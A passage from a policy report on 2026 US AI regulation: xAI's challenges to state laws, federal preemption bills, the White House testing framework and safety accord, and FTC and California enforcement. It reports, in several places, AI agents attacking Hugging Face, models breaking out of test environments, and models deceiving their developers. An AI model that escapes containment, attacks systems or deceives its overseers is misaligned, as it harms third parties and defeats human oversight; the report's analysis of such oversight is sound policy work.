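The ruling left AB 2013 in force while the case continues. *When courts become the regulator* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that the ruling did not establish that the law is constitutional. On July 22, the Knight Institute filed a brief in xAI's appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supported transparency laws on the ground that large technology companies control what the public can learn about their systems. A coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined another brief for California the same day. The appeal was still pending that summer.

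### Minnesota's nudification ban

The newest of the three cases concerns Minnesota's HF 1606, which bars companies that control a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" images with AI, with penalties of up to $500,000 per violation. The legislature passed the law by a combined 197 votes to 1, according to *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

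xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, and relied only on the First Amendment. It said that it already forbids users to make sexualized images of real people without their consent. Its main complaint, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, describes it, is that the law makes a company liable whenever a user succeeds in creating a covered image, even if the company did not know or intend it. This is a reasonable concern, because a company facing that penalty might block lawful images to be safe. The state can reply that a rule based on knowledge would reward companies for not looking.

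On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets it give a court its views without becoming a party. The department argued that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow the industry, but it did not ask the judge to grant the injunction. Its arguments were closer to the December order's reasoning than anything in the Colorado complaint, but they had little legal force unless the federal law bars states from going further. The filing also fits poorly with the White House's assurance to the Associated Press that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children.

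Judge Donovan Frank denied the injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. He reasoned that the company would have acted sooner if it had truly feared irreparable harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* on AI Challenge Watch, a site that tracks such cases. Frank did not discuss whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI appealed the same day, but Minnesota could enforce the ban in the meantime.

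## The federal AI bills of 2026

In 2025 Congress twice declined to pass proposals that would have blocked state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules. In 2026 supporters of preemption offered more federal oversight in return. In March the White House proposed to replace state rules on frontier models with little more than consultation. In June two House members proposed mandatory audits, and by September senators were discussing whether the government should be able to block a model's release. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

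### The White House framework

Trump's December 2025 order had asked two advisers to draft a federal law. On March 20 the White House published four pages of recommendations instead, titled *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They cover children, local communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce, and preemption.

In some of these areas the White House wanted new federal rules. It asked Congress to require age checks, such as asking a parent, on AI services that minors are likely to use. Those services would also have to reduce the risks of self-harm and sexual exploitation. The White House also wanted Congress to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills.

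It recommended very little on frontier models. It said that national security agencies should have enough technical expertise to understand the models and should plan for any dangers in consultation with developers. It also said that Congress should not create a new federal body to write AI rules.

The White House asked Congress to stop states from doing three things:

- Regulating AI development, which it called "inherently interstate".
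- Unduly burdening people's use of AI for anything they could lawfully do without it. The original Colorado AI Act probably did this, since a landlord can screen tenants by hand without writing an impact assessment.
- Penalizing developers for what other people unlawfully do with their models. A law like Minnesota's nudification ban might fall here, because it makes a company liable when a user succeeds in creating a forbidden image.

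States would keep their zoning powers over data centers, control over their own use of AI, and "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers". It's unclear whether that last phrase covers companion chatbot laws, which protect children but aren't generally applicable because they regulate only AI. The section on children would preserve only "generally applicable" child protection laws, which suggests that chatbot laws aren't covered.

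The White House framework proposed real federal rules on child safety, but on frontier models it would have blocked SB 53 without placing any binding duty on developers. Cantwell's response was still much milder than her response to the 2025 moratorium. According to Lawfare, she said the framework "identifies key areas to address".

### Blackburn's draft and the GUARDRAILS Act

Blackburn, who had ended the moratorium's chances in 2025, released her own draft bill, the Trump America AI Act, on March 18, two days before the White House framework. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes the bill as the clearest example of how Congress could turn the administration's priorities into law.

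Alston & Bird, however, lists important differences over copyright, the liability of AI developers, and Blackburn's proposal to repeal Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most lawsuits over what their users post. The largest technology companies were among the main supporters of preemption, but most of them depend on Section 230, and many would probably have preferred to keep the state laws rather than lose it.

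Democrats took the opposite approach with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December 2025 order. Repeal would end the order's instructions to agencies, including the plan to attach AI conditions to grants. It would do little to stop the lawsuits, because the Justice Department's power to sue states does not come from the order. Trump, who issued the order, would also have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.

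### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to sponsor a preemption bill with him. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he finally persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who changed her mind because of Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

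On June 4 they released the Great American AI Act, with the support of two more members from each party. They published it as a discussion draft, to get comments before formally introducing a bill. Many of its 269 pages are about education, job statistics and research funding.

The part on frontier models borrows heavily from SB 53, in places almost word for word. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft exempts any developer with $50 million or less in revenue, while the state laws put some duties on frontier developers of any size.

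According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a large developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework much like the one SB 53 requires. Developers would also have to publish a report with each new frontier model and tell CAISI about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days, as in SB 53.

However, the draft defines an incident differently, and the Future of Privacy Forum found that it does not require anyone to have been harmed. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which California said fell below its reporting threshold, might therefore have counted as one. But the draft leaves out SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers.

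A violation could cost a company up to $1 million for each day it continued. State attorneys general could request the incident and audit reports and seek court orders to make companies comply.

The biggest addition is a requirement that each large developer hire a private auditor licensed by CAISI within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would check whether the company was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. The second check is more important. Bullock gives the example of xAI, whose framework satisfies California's law even though it describes the company's practices only in cursory terms.

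A well-known weakness of audits is that the company pays the auditor. Illinois also requires audits, and Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, restrained only by the fear of later lawsuits. The federal draft would remove that restraint by making auditors immune from claims over losses caused by a model they have audited. It relies instead on CAISI, which would write conflict-of-interest rules and could revoke an auditor's license.

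CAISI would have to become a much stronger body to do this well. The draft would establish it in law, move it out of NIST, and authorize $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029. It currently gets $15 million, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). CAISI would write the rules for auditors, and the commerce secretary could set minimum standards for the documents that developers publish. But Lutnick would appoint CAISI's director, and Bullock notes that Lutnick, unlike some other cabinet members, had shown no public sign of taking AI safety concerns more seriously.

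### Which state laws the draft would block

In exchange, section 121 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The sponsors' summary paraphrases "specifically regulating" as "specifically targeting".

The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it. That includes setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy. They could also regulate how companies offer and use AI after deployment, and people could still bring common-law claims such as product liability.

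No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have to interpret it. Bullock expects them to consider a state law's practical effect, not just its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of certain meat, although federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". By the same reasoning, a state rule about selling or using AI would fail if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models.

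The draft would displace most of SB 53, because the law's safety frameworks and risk assessments concern what a company does before release. The sponsors agree, but they say the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law rather than preempt them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft itself makes no such distinction.

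California might be able to keep parts of SB 53 in force. An incident involving a model already on the market arguably happens after deployment, so the state could argue that its incident-reporting rule still applies to those models. It could also argue that the whistleblower section regulates how companies treat their employees. That section would be worth keeping because the draft protects only people who report a violation of federal law, while SB 53 also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

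**The RAISE Act** would be preempted for the same reasons, and New York would lose more. The federal deadline of 15 days for incident reports would replace the state's 72-hour deadline. The draft also doesn't require large developers to file statements about their owners, as the RAISE Act does. New York might keep that requirement, because a filing about ownership probably doesn't regulate the development of a model.

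Whether the draft would preempt **SB 26-189**, Colorado's replacement law, is less clear. Bullock includes it among the laws that the draft would almost certainly preempt, which seems too strong for the whole statute. When a landlord tells applicants about the software that scored them, the model has already been deployed, and the draft expressly leaves that stage to the states. Any duty on the software company to document its product before selling it is much more likely to be preempted. The Future of Privacy Forum cites this kind of law, with duties for both developers and users, as an example of one that doesn't divide neatly.

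The draft might preempt part of a companion chatbot law. A requirement to warn users that the chatbot is not human should survive, because the warning is part of how the company offers the service. Rules against encouraging self-harm are less certain, because a company could comply either by filtering the chatbot's messages, which happens after deployment, or by fine-tuning the model, which the draft counts as development. If filters work well enough, the state can argue that its law doesn't require anyone to change a model. If only fine-tuning works, a court that followed the slaughterhouse case would probably strike the rule down. The outcome would depend on engineering evidence and might differ from one product to another.

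Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who supports the draft, said it preserves "the ability of states and parents to protect children", according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The text doesn't fully guarantee that. Bullock thinks it would also block a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with intent to produce child sexual abuse material. General laws against such material would survive, but it's hard to believe any sponsor wanted to strike down the Texas law. An explicit exception for child safety would fix both problems.

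### Objections from both directions

Safety groups praised parts of the draft but opposed the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling, Roll Call reported. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

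On frontier models alone, Carson's objection is debatable. The federal duties would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways, mainly because of the audits and the power to set minimum standards. He is right about future laws, because a state that wanted to go further in 2027 or 2028, perhaps after a serious accident, could not. Bullock considers this a bigger loss than that of any existing law, since the current state laws were meant as a foundation for later ones. He concludes that the draft contains the best federal framework anyone has proposed but would do more harm than good unless the sponsors narrow the preemption.

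Bullock also found a gap in the audit rules. CAISI could penalize a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records. It is much less clear what CAISI could do if a company ignored an auditor's report that its safety measures were inadequate.

Other critics objected that the draft regulated too much. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that puts strict requirements on companies. The draft also gave the industry less than the March framework had proposed, since it would not stop states from burdening the use of AI and left developers open to product liability claims. It would give CAISI rulemaking powers, which seems to conflict with the White House's request for no new rulemaking body. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry,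 civil society and labor groups had all come out against the draft within ten days.

The sponsors responded to some of these criticisms. They said that joint enforcement with state attorneys general would mean the federal government "isn't a single point of failure", which partly answers the worry about Lutnick. They defended the three-year limit as a way to make Congress revisit the subject. Trahan's office told Bullock that it might fix the problems with whistleblowers and audits. The sponsors wrote in their FAQ that the draft would block AB 2013, California's training data law, because that law burdens startups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies.

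The case for some federal law grew stronger a week after the draft came out. On June 12 the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock objects that officials improvised the decision under powers Congress designed for other purposes, with no due process for the company, though he doesn't say whether the decision itself was right. He argues that more decisions like this are likely without a statute.

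### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of their draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* adds that the bill would set uniform national standards on these subjects to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

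Separating the frontier rules from the rest made sense because members could now support audits without taking a position on job statistics or science grants. The attack on Hugging Face had also given the bill's supporters a new argument. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems and hoped for a committee vote in September. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

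### The Senate talks

By then attention had moved to the Senate, where Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating their own bill. They published no text, and most of what is known about the bill comes from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters for *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026).

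The bill would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary might have been able to ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

The negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of a model it considered unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court. No state law in force went that far. The Senate bill would have faced the same objection that Governor Hochul made to New York's original ban on dangerous models, because officials and judges would need some way to decide how much catastrophic risk is too much. Cruz had spent 2025 trying to suspend state AI rules and waive federal ones, but he was now discussing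 a power to stop a product from being released.

In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as, in one aide's example, someone using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The proposal sounds narrower than the House draft, since it would have blocked laws based on the danger they address rather than the stage of a model's life cycle. SB 53 would presumably have been blocked, at least in part. SB 26-189 and the chatbot laws would probably have remained in force because they deal with different dangers.

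*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. If companies only had to supply proof on request, they could test their own models. That would be quick, and developers know their own models best, but they also have a strong interest in passing. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models". Cantwell, whose support was valuable because she was the top Democrat on Cruz's committee, went further and said a meaningful law would require scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models for their ability to assist sophisticated cyberattacks or the development of biological or nuclear weapons.

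Cantwell's condition makes sense for weapons, because the national laboratories employ people with knowledge of nuclear weapons that no AI company should have. But the condition would also make every major release depend on how quickly the laboratories worked. The private auditors in the House draft are a possible compromise between the two positions, though they would probably be weakest on the classified subjects that concerned Cantwell most.

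*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce the bill within a week. By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session between the November election and the new Congress in January. In October Cantwell released a separate framework on catastrophic risks, Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. On the same day a House Democrat proposed making it easier to sue AI developers, which was close to the opposite of what the White House had asked for in March.

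The table compares the three main proposals of 2026 with the House moratorium of 2025.

| Proposal | State laws blocked | Length | Federal duties | Who would enforce them | What states keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws regulating AI | Ten years | None | Nobody | Provisions with criminal penalties; laws that promote AI |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, laws that unduly burden AI use, and penalties on developers for others' misuse | No limit given | Child safety rules; nothing binding on frontier models | Existing agencies | General laws, zoning, the state's own use of AI |
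| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Three years | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports, audits | CAISI, and federal and state attorneys general | General laws, common-law claims, rules on deployment and use |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Laws on certain risks, such as AI-designed weapons | Under negotiation | Duty of care; possible block on release | Federal government, subject to court challenge | Under negotiation |

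### How to draft a preemption clause

*AI Federalism* (Bullock, 2025) set out four rules for drafting preemption before any of these proposals appeared. Preemption should be about as broad as the federal policy that comes with it. It should cover narrow kinds of state law that Congress already understands. If Congress wants nobody to regulate something, it should decide that deliberately. Preemption should also expire soon enough for Congress to learn from what happens and adjust.

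Bullock bases these rules on history. After Congress passed the airline statute in 1978, states kept regulating airport zoning and liability for damaged luggage, and nobody proposed blocking every state law about airplanes. Congress also had decades of experience with air travel by then. He argues that anyone who tried to divide authority over electricity a few years after its invention, however clever, would have done a terrible job because they could not have known what the technology would become.

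The Great American AI Act draft does badly on the first rule because its main safety duties apply only to frontier developers, while its preemption covers the development of *any* AI model. It could therefore preempt a state law on how a small company trains a hiring model without putting a federal duty in its place. "Development" is also a very broad category for the second rule.

It does better on the third rule, at least for AB 2013, because the sponsors named that law and gave a reason for removing it. But they can't have made the same judgment about laws that no state has written yet.

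Three years is much better than ten, though Bullock thinks it may still be too long and suggests two. Three years before he wrote, ChatGPT had not yet been released. The draft's time limit is also useful because only the preemption would expire. After three years, the federal duties would apparently remain as a floor and states could add to them, so the industry would have a strong reason to return to Congress and bargain for an extension.

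One solution is for the federal law to preempt only the state rules it replaces, which cover safety frameworks, incident reports and audits for frontier models. Bullock expects that most AI safety groups would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it. But this approach offers supporters of preemption very little, because it would leave every state rule on hiring software and chatbots in place.

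Bullock also discusses a proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball that would give companies more relief. It would exchange a federal transparency law for three years of preemption in four named areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and mental health. Bullock thinks the mental health category is much too broad but likes the method. Legislators can see from such a list roughly what their state would lose, which they can't see from the House draft's phrase "specifically regulating the development".

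### The defense bill and the November election

The defense bill for fiscal 2027 was the one obvious bill left to which Congress could attach a deal before January. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Other AI proposals were already competing for a place in the bill. Senators had tried to add an exemption from antitrust law for AI (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In mid-November, Tiahrt (2026) was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, to pass the bill without provisions that might hurt the AI chip industry.

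Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November 3 election and will take over in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard and tougher oversight. Republicans who want preemption now have a good reason to settle in December, while they still run the committees, but Democrats have an equally good reason to wait, since they could write the next draft themselves.

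Waiting also has limits, because Trump can veto whatever a Democratic Congress passes and Republicans will have enough senators to block most bills. A federal law will still need support from both parties, so it will probably have to trade preemption for federal duties. Unless Congress passes the FRONTIER Act before the new members take their seats in January, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

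## Voluntary agreements and enforcement, August to December 2026

While members of Congress discussed what to trade for preemption, the White House dealt with the leading AI companies directly. In August it showed them a secret procedure for reviewing new models before release, and on September 29 the leaders of six companies signed a public accord on safety with Trump. Both arrangements are voluntary and neither is federal law, so they cannot preempt state laws. The companies also remained subject to general laws on business conduct, which federal and state officials used that fall to investigate or sue some of them.

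### The August testing framework

The testing framework began with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on June 2 in response to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had also changed Lori Trahan's mind about a federal bill. Trump told agencies to protect government systems against attacks that use AI and to work with private companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He also gave officials 60 days to write a procedure for developers to show the government their most capable models early.

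The industry had already won a shorter review period. Trump postponed an earlier version of the order in May, and the version he signed set the period at 30 days instead of 90, Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies sent representatives to Washington on August 4 to review the draft. The companies agreed to the arrangement, but the White House does not plan to publish it. Most of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters, including a source for *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026).

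By these accounts, a developer can give officials a model up to 30 days before release. Officials want a nearly finished version, which makes their tests more realistic but leaves the company less time to fix what they find. Several parts of the administration share the review. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment and the company limits its own employees' use of it. This limit is stricter than anything in SB 53, which requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use but doesn't restrict it. It also addresses a real problem, since one of the models behind the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased.

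The White House has kept secret which models are covered, what the thresholds are, and which "trusted partners" get early access to the models. Under the June order, officials may classify the tests that determine coverage, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the decision. The framework reportedly covers closed-source, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, but Nolan's source said that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

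The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download. This spares their developers a review, but some developers worry that customers will prefer models that look government-approved. The exclusion also applies to the Chinese open-weight models that most concern US officials, though their developers probably would not have joined a voluntary American review.

Some of this secrecy may be justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to pass it or show an attacker what to look for. But that doesn't explain why the public can't know which companies get early access. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology.

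It is also debatable how voluntary the framework is. Trump's order ruled out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the administration created one anyway, beginning with the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its models ten days after Trump signed the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for the limited release. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

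OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a request from this administration is hard to refuse, although that experience predates the finished framework. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also saw a "de facto licensing regime", so liberals aren't the only ones making this complaint. The federal arrangement is closer to the "50 Approvals" that Trump complained about in 2025 than either SB 53 or the RAISE Act is.

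CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, made separate agreements with developers in May. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that these let it evaluate models before and after release. CAISI's role is much less clear under the August framework, which puts no single agency in charge. Trahan argued that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", and her FRONTIER Act would put it in one.

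### The companies' warnings and the Republican response

On September 12, less than six weeks after the Washington meeting, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the swarm of OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed, and Altman added that he wanted the government's help with international coordination.

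Trump rejected all of this on September 14. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers. He also wrote that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position the next day. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He added that a moratorium on developing AI would cause the country to lose its lead over China. Altman had not asked for a moratorium, and had said that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping".

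David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made a better argument when he wrote that the executives should slow down, without waiting for anyone's permission, if their unreleased models frightened them. Demanding a particular law before doing so looked to him like an attempt to get rules that favored their own companies. Vice President Vance likewise said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop before asking for regulation. Both replies appear in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

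As Sacks said, nothing stopped a company from slowing down alone, and OpenAI said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. But a company that pauses for long may fall behind its rivals. If the rivals agree to slow down together, they may run into antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A federal rule that applied to all of them would avoid both problems.

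The executives also had something to gain, because Anthropic and OpenAI hoped to sell shares to the public. Experts told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk distracted from present harms, such as the use of AI in war. These are good reasons to examine the companies' preferred rules closely, but weaker reasons to dismiss the warning, because the attack on Hugging Face had already happened.

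Some Republicans disagreed with Trump, though they didn't agree with each other on what to do:

- Thom Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the 2025 moratorium, rejected the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, after which Congress could turn some of them into law.
- Josh Hawley promoted a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of control.
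- Nathaniel Moran of Texas was sponsoring a House bill with the California Democrat Ted Lieu to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.
- Susan Collins, who was in a tight race in Maine, called for balancing AI's promise against its risks. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate, went further and said "we must slow down development of AI".

None of this led to a vote. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, saw no proposal ready for a vote, and several senators told Roll Call that their party had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at its September 15 policy lunch.

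### The September accord

Johnson had said he and Trump were "summoning" the AI leaders to the White House. The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29 with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft had attended the August meeting but did not sign the accord. It had published its own code of conduct two weeks earlier.

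Trump posted the accord on social media, so the public can read it, unlike the August framework. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do, and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are supposed to keep models from hacking other systems.
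2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that problems are fixed.

As written, the agreement is stricter than SB 53 in two ways. It calls for outside audits, which California's legislators removed from their bill. It also covers a model that breaks out of its test environment, even if no one is injured. Half the signatories (Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) had already disclosed incidents of the kind they were promising to prevent, in which models reached outside systems during tests.

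The accord's weakness is that each company judges its own compliance. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. By contrast, the June House draft would have let CAISI and state attorneys general check the auditors' work. CAISI has no role in the accord's four layers, although a company could perhaps invite it to be the outside evaluator.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), but a company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord itself. It might face one under other laws. If a company falsely told customers that outside auditors checked its models, the FTC or a state could accuse it of deception. If it wrote the four layers into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, California could sue it for not following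 them. The accord may therefore be easiest to enforce through one of the state laws the administration wanted to remove.

The administration presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vance spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The signatories, however, agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

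The same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). He also asked Congress to write the new term into law. The new term doesn't affect any company's duties. He also planned a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A few days later, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the federal government's work on AI, as Clark reported in *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026).

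### The AI Safety Board bill

Also on September 29, Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill in the Senate that would have created an AI Safety Board with access to models 45 days before release. The table compares the bill with the three voluntary arrangements of 2026.

| | Who examines the model | When | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements, May | CAISI | Before and after release | Voluntary agreements |
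| White House framework, August | Officials from several parts of the administration | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary, under an executive order |
| White House accord, September | The company, an outside auditor and a board committee | During training and deployment | Voluntary promise |
| AI Safety Board bill | The new board | 45 days before release | An act of Congress, had it passed |

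The main difference between the accord and the bill is that the accord gives the government no access to a model at any time. Any later president could also drop the August framework, whereas a law would have lasted beyond this administration. Timing was a smaller disagreement, since the 90-day review in the earlier version of Trump's June order was twice as long as the one Democrats wanted.

The objection to a fixed 45-day period is that it delays every covered release, including harmless ones, in an industry where companies often release models within weeks of each other. Supporters could answer that OpenAI had already accepted a delay on GPT-5.6 when no law set the length of the review.

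Cruz voted against this bill, but he did not oppose all federal testing. He had spent that month negotiating a Senate bill that might have let the government block unsafe models and would have given him preemption in return.

### General law as a means of control

Trump wrote in a September post, quoted by Roll Call, that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". By mid-November the FTC, the state of California and a group of private organizations had all acted against AI companies without waiting for Congress.

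The FTC acted first. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission had begun its inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

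The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. The inquiry fits fairly well with its decision to set aside the Rytr order, where it objected to punishing a company for what customers might do with its tool, because the commission is now asking about the companies' own safeguards. It has not accused anyone of breaking the law, but an inquiry can affect a company long before any accusation. Anthropic said this one could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

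Officials could also abuse this power. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and warns about officials who punish their critics. The subpoena to OpenAI is some evidence that retaliation did not motivate the FTC's inquiry. Still, a law that set out safety duties in advance would give officials less room to choose their targets.

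California sued OpenAI on November 15 under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The unfair-competition law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. Nuisance law, which states have often used against polluters, lets a court order a defendant to end a condition that harms the public.

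Bonta turned to these older laws after the state concluded that the attack on Hugging Face fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The laws are flexible enough to cover dangers that legislators didn't foresee. But they give developers little guidance beforehand, and Bonta will have to persuade a judge that a failed software experiment qualifies as a public nuisance.

Three days before California sued, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, as LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reported. No state has passed a law that goes nearly that far. A judge would probably be very reluctant to halt a whole industry's work without direction from a legislature, but the groups could benefit from a narrower order or from any documents the lawsuit uncovers.

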